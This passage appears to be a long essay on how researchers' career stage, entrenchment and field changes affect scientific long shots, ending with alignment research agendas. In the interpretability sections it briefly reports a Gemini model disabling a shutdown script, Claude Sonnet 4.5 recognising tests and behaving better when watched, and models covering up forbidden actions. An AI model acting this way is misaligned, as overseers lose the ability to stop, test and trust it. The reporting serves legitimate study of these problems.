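Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals within it. Azoulay's team calculated what share of each author's earlier papers fell in the star's subfields. Authors with no earlier papers there published about 12 percent more in those subfields after the death, while those with the largest share published no more than before.

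The entrants were new to the subfield but, the team says, "not necessarily novice scientists". Only about 1 percent of the papers in these subfields came from people publishing for the first time. That figure probably understates beginners' role. The team could identify only American medical school faculty and people with NIH grants, so they would have missed a student who wrote one paper and left science.

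Papers by people who would later join a national academy or become Hughes investigators rose by about 23 percent, compared with about 7 percent for people who never did. This hints that many entrants were established enough to move into a new area but had not yet reached the top of their careers. It doesn't show that they lacked permanent posts.

Some other subfield may have lost what this one gained. Azoulay's team infers this because scientists working on topics close to the star's didn't publish more in total after the death. But this check left out anyone who first entered the subfield after the death, and those people produced most of the growth. It is reasonable to guess that they dropped other work, but there is little evidence for it.

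### Why outsiders had stayed away

The simplest explanation, that stars use their power over money and journals to keep rivals out, can apply to only a few of them. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals.

Azoulay's team thinks outsiders were reluctant to challenge somebody so eminent. If so, the deaths of the most eminent stars should have let in the most newcomers, and on several measures they did. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent in the subfields of stars with above-median citations and by 4 percent in the rest. For grant money, the figures were 18 and 1 percent. But in the subfields of academy members and Hughes investigators, the most distinguished group, the increase was only about 3 percent and could have been due to chance.

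Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) gives two outside views of how this might work. Aaron Clauset, who studies academic careers, says that a superstar "doesn't have to exert power themselves in order to be powerful", because many people have a stake in the star's ideas. The philosopher Kevin Zollman says that getting a new idea into a tight-knit field takes effort, and that scientists usually have more ideas than time.

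Zollman's point means that even slight discouragement can have a large effect. Suppose an outsider has one idea worth 10 in the star's subfield and another worth 9 elsewhere. If the star's presence cuts the chance that colleagues will take up the first idea by 15 percent, that idea is worth only 8.5, and the outsider will choose the second. Nobody has blocked the outsider, who gives up very little by switching, but the subfield never gets the better idea.

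A star's death doesn't always open a field to newcomers, because the researchers who remain can still keep them out. Azoulay's team split the subfields of the more highly cited stars in half on each of several measures of how closed they were. The table shows how much the number of papers by non-collaborators rose in each half.

| Measure of how closed the subfield is | Less closed half | More closed half |
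|---|---|---|
| How similar its papers are to one another | 22% | 7% |
| How often two co-authors of one person have also written together | 14% | 7% |
| How many of the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH grants held by the star's collaborators | 19% | 9% |

The pattern is consistent, but each difference is uncertain, and the pattern disappears for less cited stars. The evidence is also correlational, and a subfield where everybody works together may put newcomers off for other reasons, such as needing rare skills.

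A star scientist may deter outsiders most while still doing excellent work. After a star's death, gains tended to be larger where the star had been ahead of others in the subfield, using newer references and newer combinations of topics. Nearly all the growth came in the subfields of stars who died at 60 or younger, where papers by non-collaborators rose by 11 percent, compared with 1 percent for older stars. The 1 percent estimate is imprecise, but it gives no support to the idea that the oldest scientists hold a field back the most. Some evidence does support the idea that ageing stars were clinging to stale ideas, since the subfields that gained most had been slowing down before the death.

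### What collaborators lose

In an earlier study, *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly and found that their co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower.

The study compared 5,267 faculty co-authors of stars who died with similar co-authors of stars who had not. It weighted each paper by how often its journal is cited. On that measure, the co-authors' output fell by about 8 percent after the star's death, or about 5 percent excluding papers written with the star. The decline became clear only three or four years after the death, and output showed no sign of recovering, so grief is an unlikely cause.

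The most likely explanation for the co-authors' losses is that they had lost a source of ideas. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang found the largest losses among co-authors who worked on topics most similar to the star's, and among those whose star was highly cited. Losing a powerful friend doesn't seem to explain the losses. Co-authors lost no more when the star had sat on an NIH panel, and the star's former students and postdocs lost no more than others. The star's grant money also made little difference.

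The loss shrank steadily with the co-author's career age, and for people more than 25 years past their final degree it was too small to tell from zero. Dov Lerner therefore probably benefits more from collaborating with a leading alignment researcher than an older colleague would. But if he wants to enter that researcher's area from outside with a different idea, the researcher's presence may discourage him.

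The two studies are reasonably consistent. Co-authors published 21 percent less in the star's subfields but only about 8 percent less overall, so they may have moved some of their work to other topics. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

### Stars as risk-takers and as obstacles

Both studies measure what other people did after a star died, not whether stars avoid risk in their own research. A star who worked only on long shots could still discourage outsiders from entering the subfield, because the discouragement comes from the star's standing. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence against giving long shots to secure senior researchers. They suggest that when a famous person takes up a direction, fewer others may try a different approach to the same problem.

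How much a researcher deters others depends on their standing in the particular field. Hanne Brandt, whose standing is in physics, would probably deter very few people in alignment, while Lerner might deter more. The stars in the study had far more influence than either of them, and nobody has shown that the effect exists at Lerner's level.

Stars can also draw people into a field. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang argue that stars make an area visible to less prominent scientists and keep supplying it with ideas. When hardly anyone is working on a long shot, attracting people may matter more than keeping rivals away. The 2019 study can't test this because it follows subfields around papers that stars had already published.

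Azoulay and colleagues have been cautious about whether stars stay too long. In the abstract of the paper's 2018 version, they wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but they left that line out of the published abstract. They also wrote in 2018 that stars were unlikely to be a net loss to science, and in the published conclusion they call the effect on society ambiguous. Keeping newcomers out might help a field in its early years by letting people build on shared assumptions. The chance to dominate a field one day might also encourage researchers to take risks at the start. If so, weakening the position of established stars would give unknown researchers one less reason to attempt a long shot.

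All of this evidence comes from academic biology and medicine, where most researchers work in small, fairly separate clusters. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields with a different structure. They expect insiders to inherit a star's position in fields that need very expensive shared equipment, because insiders control access to it. New people and ideas may enter more easily in fields where people work alone or in very small groups, such as pure mathematics. They leave open whether the findings hold in companies, where the market has more influence over which approaches people pursue.

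## Does youth matter, or being new to the field?

Many of the scientists who moved into a subfield after its star scientist died were new to the topic but had been publishing elsewhere for years. Kuhn credited new theories to people who are young or new to a field, without separating the two groups. Rappa and Debackere (1992), in *Youth and scientific innovation*, quote him alongside a rival view that age itself matters less than what comes with it, such as professional standing, specialised interests and loyalty to a school of thought.

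Beginners are usually both young and new to the field, so we can't learn which of the two helps by counting beginners' breakthroughs. The useful comparisons involve people who are young or new to the field, but not both.

| | New to alignment | Long established in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Young | A first-year doctoral student | Dov Lerner, 28 |
| Older | Hanne Brandt, 56 | A professor with twenty years in the field |

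If youth helps, Lerner should do better on a long shot than the professor, who knows the field equally well, and if newness helps, Brandt should do better than the professor. Testing this requires data on people's whole careers, including when they entered each field. Even then, people who keep changing fields may have unusual temperaments, which may explain their success more than being new does.

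### Scientists who keep changing fields

Lin, Risha, Leahey and Wu came close to this test in *The Longevity of Innovation*, which draws on 49 million publications by 3 million scientists. Simply counting the fields each person had worked in would make anyone with a long career look broad, so they measured how fast new fields kept appearing. They fitted the formula

*F* ∝ *N*^β

where *N* is the number of papers a scientist has published so far and *F* is the number of fields those papers cover. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. At that rate, ten times as many papers cover about five times as many fields (10^0.72 ≈ 5.2). The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23, which gives only 1.7 times as many.

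Lin and colleagues then divided 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years into four groups by β and tracked how often each group's papers ranked among the most disruptive 5 percent. The rate fell with career age in all four groups. But the quarter with the highest β, the "generalists", had a higher rate than the quarter with the lowest, the "specialists", at every career stage. Late-career generalists had about the same rate as specialists at the start of their careers.

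Scores on this measure fall with career age for everyone, but a lifelong habit of moving between subjects roughly makes up for the decline. James Evans, who worked with Lin and Wu on the study of ageing and disruption, says in Steimer's article that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas". That looks too strong for the generalists. Specialists' most-cited reference tended to date from early in their careers, while generalists were more likely to rely on something newer.

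Breadth of reading doesn't seem to explain their lead. The more fields a paper cited, the less likely it was to be highly disruptive, and teams of generalists did better than other teams at every level of breadth. Lin and colleagues suggest that moving helps because it forces people to replace what they relied on before.

Other explanations are possible. Generalists were already ahead in their first years, when they had made few moves, so they may have differed from specialists from the start. Scientists also tend to resemble their doctoral advisers in β, which points to training or selection. Generalists wrote more papers alone, and small teams usually score higher on the disruption index anyway. The index has the weaknesses its critics describe, and β measures a habit, so it can't show the effect of a single move. For example, Brandt, who spent thirty years in physics and then moved once,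 might well count as a specialist by that measure.

An event that put unfamiliar work in front of everyone would help separate temperament from exposure. North American university libraries created one by accident when they adopted new cataloguing rules, mostly in the 1980s. The rules changed the shelf position of journals named after an organisation. The *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for example, moved from A to J, so anyone looking for it passed different journals. Universities made the change in different years, and *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) used the differences in timing to compare 523,511 researchers at 115 universities.

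After the change, researchers whom Nahm and colleagues classed as more open cited newer and less familiar work, and their papers became more innovative than those of less open colleagues. Researchers with deep experience relied more on old, familiar references, but their experience made no significant difference to how innovative their papers were. This suggests that experience doesn't stop someone from benefiting from unfamiliar ideas, and that exposure to them isn't enough. But rearranging shelves introduces far less novelty than changing fields, so the experiment is better evidence of who benefits than of how much Brandt would.

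### First-time authors and fresh teams

*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025), a study of more than 29 million articles published between 1941 and 2020, found that teams with a larger share of beginners wrote more disruptive papers in every decade and in all 19 disciplines. It classed authors as beginners if they had no earlier publication, early-career if they had first published between one and ten years before, and senior if they had first published earlier than that.

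The relationship is very weak. The correlation with disruption was 0.11 for the share of beginners, 0.002 for the share of early-career authors and −0.08 for the share of seniors. Squared, these correlations mean that the share of beginners accounts for about 1.2 percent of the variation in disruption and the share of seniors for about 0.6 percent. With 29 million papers, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant, so the consistency of the pattern is more impressive than its size. Lerner, who first published six years ago, is no longer a beginner but an early-career author, and the share of early-career authors had almost no correlation with disruption.

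The disruption index may produce some of the correlation. Kamal and Baten found that teams with many beginners cite less popular work, which tends to raise a disruption score by itself. They therefore also measured novelty, judged by the mix of journals in the reference list, and teams with many beginners scored higher on that too. But someone who doesn't know which journals are usually cited together will sometimes cite an unusual mix by accident.

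Beginner-heavy teams also received fewer citations overall, although their most disruptive papers were highly cited. Their papers were more disruptive when the beginners' coauthors were early-career rather than senior. Packalen and Bhattacharya's biomedical study, *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, seems to conflict with this, since young first authors were most likely to take up recent ideas when the last author was more experienced. Taking up a recent idea is different from displacing an old one, so both results could be right.

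First-time authors are nearly always young as well as new, so these results can't separate the two. Research on "fresh" teams, whose members have not worked together before, comes closer to doing so, because the members can be any age. According to Kamal and Baten, a 2021 study by Zeng and colleagues found that such teams were more likely to produce original or multidisciplinary work. But the project may come first, since someone with an unusual idea may need to find new collaborators. If fresh teams do help, a field can benefit without anyone changing subject. Brandt gets this benefit automatically in alignment, where she has worked with nobody, and Lerner could get it by finding new co-authors.

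### The penalty for moving

But a large 2025 study in *Nature* by Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers move from their past work, the less impact their new work has, an effect they call the pivot penalty. If it applied to long shots in the same way, sending Brandt into alignment would look like a mistake.

Hill and colleagues measured how much later work used a paper, while Lin's team, like Kamal and Baten, measured disruption. Kamal and Baten found that the two measures tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose that 100 papers by people who stay in their area average 20 citations each, and 4 of them displace earlier work. Another 100 papers by people who move far from their area average 14 citations each, and 6 displace earlier work. In this invented example, the movers' papers have a pivot penalty of 30 percent but are 50 percent more likely to displace earlier work.

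The studies also measure movement differently. The pivot penalty applies to a single paper, based on its distance from the author's earlier work, whereas β describes a whole career. Frequent movers may face the penalty repeatedly and still do more disruptive work than people who stay put. They may also get better at moving with practice.

The penalty may be smaller than it looks. One reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. Work that crosses fields often wins recognition late, so early citation counts would understate its impact. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. A physicist who starts citing machine-learning journals may be studying the same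 equations as before, and a biologist can take up a completely new problem without leaving the usual journals.

Someone choosing who should attempt a long shot needs evidence about rare, very large successes, and average citations and disruption scores provide little. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) provides some, from applicants to doctoral programmes who wanted to change discipline. Admissions committees were less likely to accept them, though a reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. Those who got in were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact.

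The outsiders whom committees accepted did no better than their classmates, which suggests that some of the caution was justified. If committees had simply been prejudiced, the few outsiders they accepted would have had to be unusually good, and should have done better. The applicants also had no reputation or professional network to lose by moving, so part of the penalty must come from something else, such as missing training. That part affects students who change discipline as well as professors.

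### Who worked on neural networks before they were respectable?

Neural networks were once a long shot. Prominent AI researchers argued that an early version, the perceptron, was fundamentally flawed, and in the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people still worked on the subject. By the end of the 1980s there were several thousand. Rappa and Debackere surveyed these researchers in 1990 and received 720 replies (*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, 1991). They classed as pioneers the quarter of respondents who had entered the field before it was widely accepted.

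For a closer comparison they looked at 377 respondents who worked in universities, 95 of them pioneers.

| | Pioneers | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Students when they entered | Nearly 70% | About 54% |
| Average age at entry, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average age at entry, graduates | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Professional experience at entry, graduates | 8.1 years | 8.8 years |

The survey may have missed some older pioneers because it could reach only people still publishing on neural networks in 1988 or 1989. Rappa and Debackere note that graduate pioneers, who were about ten years older when they started, were more likely to have retired by then. This weakens the result that seems to favor youth, which is the opposite of Messeri's finding that the geologists with the longest careers moved first.

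That effect would have to be large to explain the gap. If 54 percent of the pioneers had originally been students, the same as among later entrants, graduates would have to have been only half as likely as students to remain in the field for the survey to find 70 percent. Retirement alone seems unlikely to explain this, since a graduate who entered at 34 in 1970 was only 54 in 1990. Graduates may also have given up on neural networks more often because they had other lines of research to return to, which could make up the difference.

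Student pioneers don't seem to have been bolder than older ones. Both groups gave similar reasons for entering the field, putting more weight than later entrants on its intellectual appeal and less on funding, recognition or the views of leading researchers. Pioneers said they would keep going for more than ten years at the current rate of progress, while later entrants said two to five. The reasons people gave for entering may be distorted, because they made the decision long before, and those whose gamble succeeded have good reason to remember it as a matter of conviction.

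Across the whole group, the availability of funding did matter less to students than to graduates. Rappa and Debackere make the same point as Giddings about having no reputation to lose, and add that a failed idea is a normal part of a student's learning. A doctoral place also provides a few years of income that doesn't depend on results, much as tenure does. The students working on neural networks may have had this security in common with the older geologists working on moving continents. Researchers in between, such as Lerner, who is no longer a student and has no permanent post, don't have it.

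### When the field moved instead

Neural networks later put established researchers in the position of newcomers in their own field. In 2012 a network called AlexNet beat older image-recognition methods by a wide margin, and deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, soon took over the field. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published in the preceding decade at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. On average, these researchers had been active for more than ten years when the change came.

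Each year the team scored, from 0 to 100, how similar the text of a researcher's new papers was to that of their earlier ones. From 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year. The researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work were the most likely to reach the top 5 or 10 percent by impact. This is the reverse of the pivot penalty, in a period when old expertise was losing its value.

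Career age had no meaningful relationship with impact in this group. The most productive researchers and those who kept working with the same co-authors changed direction least. This fits an explanation based on investment in a subject better than one based on age. However, all 5,359 researchers were already in the field, so the study can't compare them with people who arrived from elsewhere. Junior researchers were also more likely to drop out of the data, which may hide some differences.

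The benefit of moving to new topics was modest and took years to appear, and about a fifth of it reflected the topics' growing popularity. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, those who stayed close to their old work published 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was only about one point lower, a difference that could have been chance. The citation penalty for staying close was near zero from 2013 to 2015 but grew to about 2.8 points for every ten points of similarity by 2022. Researchers judged on the first three years would have gained little in citations by moving and would have had fewer papers.

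Those researchers also had strong evidence that the new direction worked. Someone who takes a long shot has no result like AlexNet to follow, so the pivot penalty is probably the better guide when deciding whether to move. The deep-learning result shows how valuable the same move might be if the long shot succeeds.

### A professor and a student who are both new

Brandt and a first-year doctoral student are equally new to alignment, but Brandt already knows the mathematics of systems with very many interacting parts. Bao and colleagues observe that people who change direction successfully often apply a method they already know to a new problem, and Brandt might do that. The student has to learn a method and the field at the same time. Bao and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Zeng and colleagues, which found that switching topics often lowers productivity for early-career researchers and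 raises it for people later in their careers.

They also give up different things. Brandt gives up a rate of publishing physics papers that took her decades to reach, and she may keep using favourite ideas that don't suit the new subject. She can absorb the lost output because her salary doesn't depend on it. The student has no output to lose, but if the doctoral applicants are a guide, a student from another discipline has a higher risk of not finishing the degree.

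Both the applicants and Brandt need someone inside the field. For the applicants, a reference from the target discipline accounted for most of the difference at admission. Brandt would need someone like Lerner, who knows what people in alignment have already tried. If the two wrote a paper together, they would be a fresh team with one member new to the field and one who knows it well, and neither would have to be young for that to work.

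Brandt would also choose her own problem. Rappa and Debackere cite research on graduate education suggesting that students readily leave that choice to their supervisors. A student can therefore be new to alignment and still spend the whole doctorate on a supervisor's old idea.

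## Why do researchers stay with their own agendas?

A supervisor may keep giving students the same idea because it is still promising, or because abandoning it would be painful. It is hard to tell which with long shots. Long shots need someone who will carry on through years without results but stop once the idea is no longer worth the effort.

Researchers seem to take up new topics more readily than they drop old ones, as newly tenured professors did in the study by Tripodi and colleagues. The most productive machine-learning researchers in the study by Bao and colleagues changed direction least. They probably had the most to lose by moving, which can be a good reason to stay but can also keep researchers on work they should leave.

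### Expertise, investment and reputation

Entrenchment is the loss of flexibility that comes from deep investment in one way of thinking. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the Trade-Off Between Expertise and Flexibility*, traces it to the stable mental models that experts build of their subject. These models help experts recognise a familiar kind of problem at once, but make it hard to see the problem in another way. Dane expects experts to stay more flexible if their surroundings keep changing or if they also work outside their specialty. If Dane is right, entrenchment should be weaker in alignment than in a settled science.

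In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also admits that researchers in the field, itself included, are strongly biased towards intellectually satisfying techniques. The team once investigated why Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Tools for examining the model's internals took a lot of resources to run, so the researchers started by reading its written reasoning. They found that the model had been told to finish its maths problems and also to allow the shutdown, and could not do both. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. A team more attached to its usual techniques might have spent months studying the internals.

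Sunk investment can keep researchers on their own agendas even when they clearly see the alternative. Suppose Hanne Brandt has spent two years building software for her agenda and has trained six people to use it. She can't get the two years back, so they should not affect her decision. But the software and the training still exist, and she should count whatever they will contribute in future. It is easy to confuse that future value with the time already spent.

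Reputation can keep researchers on an agenda even after they have changed their minds about it. Somebody known for a thesis may keep defending it in public, or narrow it until no result could count against it. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts this even for people with permanent jobs, because a sharp change of course makes their earlier decisions look poor. When the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, one commenter thanked the team and wrote, "Most people pivot quietly." A quiet change protects the founder's reputation, but newcomers may keep joining an agenda that its founder no longer believes in.

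### When is it reasonable to stay?

Expertise built up in one line of research is worth less in another, so researchers who change agendas produce less at first. Suppose Dov Lerner's agenda has become less promising, so that a year of his work there is worth 0.8. In a better agenda, his work would be worth 0.7 a year for the first two years, while he caught up, and 1 a year after that. After two years he would have produced 1.4 by moving and 1.6 by staying. After three years the totals would be equal, and from then on he would have produced more by moving.

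Lerner should therefore move if he expects to work more than three more years, and stay if he expects to work fewer. The years he has already spent matter only because of the skill he would leave behind. If AI makes human researchers obsolete in two years, he should stay.

This assumes that his agenda produces something useful every year. Many long shots produce nothing useful unless they succeed, so the main question is how a run of years without results changes the odds of success. Suppose two agendas, one fast and one slow, each have a 10 percent chance of being workable. If workable, the fast one has a 40 percent chance each year of showing a clear sign of progress, and the slow one has a 5 percent chance. An unworkable agenda never shows one.

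| Years without a sign | Chance that the fast agenda is workable | Chance that the slow agenda is workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 6.2% |

Three years without results are a good reason to leave an agenda that was expected to produce them quickly, but almost no reason to leave a slow one. A researcher who stays with a slow agenda for ten years may be reasonable, but colleagues can't tell that person from someone who is merely attached to it.

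One remedy is to decide in advance when to check whether a direction shows promise. The DeepMind team aims to find out within two weeks. If exploration ends without an insight that helps on some measurable task, the team recommends at most one extension, also with a deadline, and ideally a talk with somebody outside the project. Researchers can then try another approach to the same problem, so they may drop many methods without giving up the goal.

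Two weeks is much too short for the slow agenda in the table, and the team accepts that some research needs longer. It also says its members disagree about how much undirected basic science to do. But it believes that many researchers "err toward persisting too long on unproductive threads", and that the hard part is working out which ideas deserve perseverance.

### MIRI gives up its main research push

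The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began working on alignment long before most of the field existed, has been unusually open about an agenda that failed. In 2017 MIRI began several new research directions while continuing its mathematical work on the nature of agents. According to Soares, its executive director at the time, the new directions grew out of separate ideas that he, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky had.

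MIRI hoped to find a different basis for building AI, one that would make an AI's reasoning transparent from the start. When developers train a network until its answers score well, nobody designs the reasoning that results. MIRI also said in its *2018 update* (2018) that it would keep most of its research private by default, so few outsiders could tell whether the approach was sound.

MIRI's confidence in the project fell gradually. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) called the first full year's progress "steady and significant", though slower than the group would have liked. At the end of 2019, MIRI still saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. After the project had run for between three and four years, Soares wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main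 work.

No single result refuted the idea. Soares still had some hope for the theory, and was unsure whether progress was slow because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He changed his mind partly because of the slow pace. He thought the field had to succeed before very capable AI arrived, and that if work was going slowly enough, it was better to give up and look for something with a real chance. A short horizon favoured leaving in MIRI's case, because half of a new foundation for AI would be of little use, but it favours staying in Lerner's case, because his agenda produces something every year.

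The people who made this decision had invested years in their work. Soares had been executive director since 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000. Neither was a tenured professor, but both had something like tenure's protection because donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year, enough that it did not hold a formal fundraiser while it looked for a new strategy.

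Their staff had less protection. Some kept trying to rescue the 2017 work and some moved to other experiments, but others left because MIRI was moving away from the research that had suited them. When a senior researcher ends a long shot, much of the harm may fall on the specialists hired for it, and a kind leader might keep going too long for that reason alone.

Another ambitious push in 2020 and 2021 also failed. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, later called it "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee could be right, since a good bet can lose, but someone attached to the project would say the same thing either way. Only a record of the odds people gave beforehand could settle the question.

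In 2023 MIRI changed strategy again and put policy and public communication ahead of research. In its announcement, MIRI said that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough, and that the release of ChatGPT had made governments more likely to act. One reader asked whether staff recruited for technical ability and optimism about solving alignment could do such different work. To guard against attachment to its own ideas, MIRI said in the same announcement that it wanted to keep its identity small, so that it could "just ditch" any old belief or strategy that proved wrong.

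MIRI has shown that it can give up its methods. It is less clear whether it could give up the thesis it is best known for, that alignment is extremely difficult. Soares's team remained just as pessimistic about other groups' proposals after its own had failed. Each failure was consistent with the thesis, so giving up a method hurt the reputations of MIRI's leaders less than it would have hurt those of people known for saying that the method would work.

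### Two interpretability teams lower their sights

Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. When Filan (2023) interviewed him, he had graduated from Cambridge, done several research internships and worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic on reverse-engineering language models, and he was about to join DeepMind. He announced his team's change of direction less than three years later, in December 2025. Like Lerner, he was still an early-career researcher by career age but had high standing in his field. Wiblin describes him as one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability.

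The team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would make any part of a model's internal activity interpretable. It learned the most from testing them on practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few of the components the autoencoders extract would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this proved largely false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models.

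In another example, Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference to weaken its awareness of being tested, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, despite years of work on them. The DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

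*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers judge interpretability methods against simpler ones that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. The objection is fair for some of the tests, since a method could reveal a lot about a model and still remove knowledge from it clumsily. It is less convincing for the classifier. The team had made that prediction because it believed the components captured something real, so the failure was evidence against its own view.

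Critics had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. The team thanks a colleague, Rohin Shah, for being right about many of these points "well before we were". A commenter who in 2021 had deliberately left interpretability off a list of important safety problems called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Entrenchment would produce this kind of delay, but a critic who doubts every long shot will also be right about most of them.

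The team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering but kept most of its skills. It argues that experience with model internals and with testing rival explanations of a model's behaviour is valuable for other safety problems. Moving therefore meant giving up less than in Lerner's example.

Anthropic's team held to the larger goal for longer. In a 2021 paper, which testingthewaters (2026) quotes at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the team compared the task to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped for the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and said recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

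The team's priorities changed over the following year or so, and Lindsey announced the change in December 2026. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but the team changed course largely because other work had become more urgent. Anthropic's models and others had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less than before. In terms of Lerner's choice, the alternative became more valuable, which can justify leaving an agenda even if its own prospects haven't changed.

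Lindsey did not help set the team's goal in 2021, so his reputation was less tied to it than Olah's. Nanda had worked on the original programme and gave up its goal anyway. The researchers at both companies could change their minds without having to find a new job.

All these cases come from people who announced what they were doing, so we can't tell from them how often founders change course. People who stay with a failing agenda out of attachment seldom say so, and may not realize it.

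### One who stayed and one who went back

OpenAI's Leo Gao published a defence of full reverse-engineering, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. He argues that practical methods will eventually stop working and that future AI will probably look very different from today's, so researchers need knowledge that will carry over.

Gao also points to progress. A well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours his team, as he partly concedes, because they train new models designed to be easier to understand, while the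 2022 study analysed an existing one.

None of these reasons is based on the effort already spent, which counts against the idea that Gao is simply attached to his agenda. He also describes an incentive that pushes people out of it. Few people want to write a paper that passes a stricter test, because its result may look no more impressive than an older one.

A sceptic replied that no one could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The sceptic asked why the approach should be called ambitious if Gao would settle for less. Another reader thought "promising" should mean that an approach could produce results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Much of the disagreement is about how long to allow for results. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful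 within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful within two to five.

Teams don't all need to make the same choice. One commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing different approaches, and the DeepMind team agrees that ideally some researchers should follow their curiosity. Another commenter worried about who would do this. Older alignment researchers who had given up on fundamentally understanding intelligence at least knew what they had given up on, the commenter wrote, but the next generation might give up without ever learning what the goal was.

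Cammarata suggests that the field of interpretability may have stopped studying individual neurons too soon. The field began with that work, but many researchers lost faith in it when they found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, including a famous one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This evidence convinced Cammarata too. He now thinks he and the others misread it, and that most of the apparent muddle came from ordinary flaws in the model's design and from weak tools.

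According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now says the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. After design improvements that didn't change the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent were.

Cammarata helped develop techniques for studying single neurons when he worked at OpenAI, so his return to them could be a sign of attachment. But he had been pessimistic for years, and other researchers can repeat the comparison between the old and new models. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton also has a stake in the question, since ARC's long shot depends on the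 view that labelling neurons isn't enough.

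## Who started the main alignment agendas, and at what career stage?

Nate Soares gave up a research push he had helped start at MIRI, and Chris Olah's team at Anthropic has moved away from its 2021 goal. Neither was a senior researcher when he first proposed an agenda. Soares had recently left a software job, and Olah had never finished a university degree. If most alignment agendas came from people at that career stage, that would be some reason to expect the field's long shots to come from people like Dov Lerner, who is 28 and on a short grant, rather than people like Hanne Brandt, the tenured physicist.

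The table lists thirteen well-known agendas as a rough test, with the idea behind each one and its state in 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

| Agenda | Idea | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Find a mathematical theory of what a goal-directed agent is | MIRI moved on; a small community continues |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Have an AI learn what a person wants by working with them | Influenced later work on learning goals |
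| Learning from human preferences | Train a system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour | Standard in training chatbots |
| Debate and amplification | Use AI to help people judge work they couldn't check alone | Active, with new methods in 2025 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a theory of agents from the mathematics of learning | A two-person group |
| Learned optimisation | Work out when training produces a system with goals of its own | A main concern of several safety teams |
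| Circuits | Trace how a network's neurons combine to produce behaviour | A large field, with some goals narrowed |
| Natural abstractions | Test whether different minds learn the same basic concepts | One to ten full-time researchers |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Use neuroscience to prepare for AI that works like a brain | Its founder still works on it |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Get a model to report what it knows when nobody can check | Led to ARC's search for mechanistic explanations |
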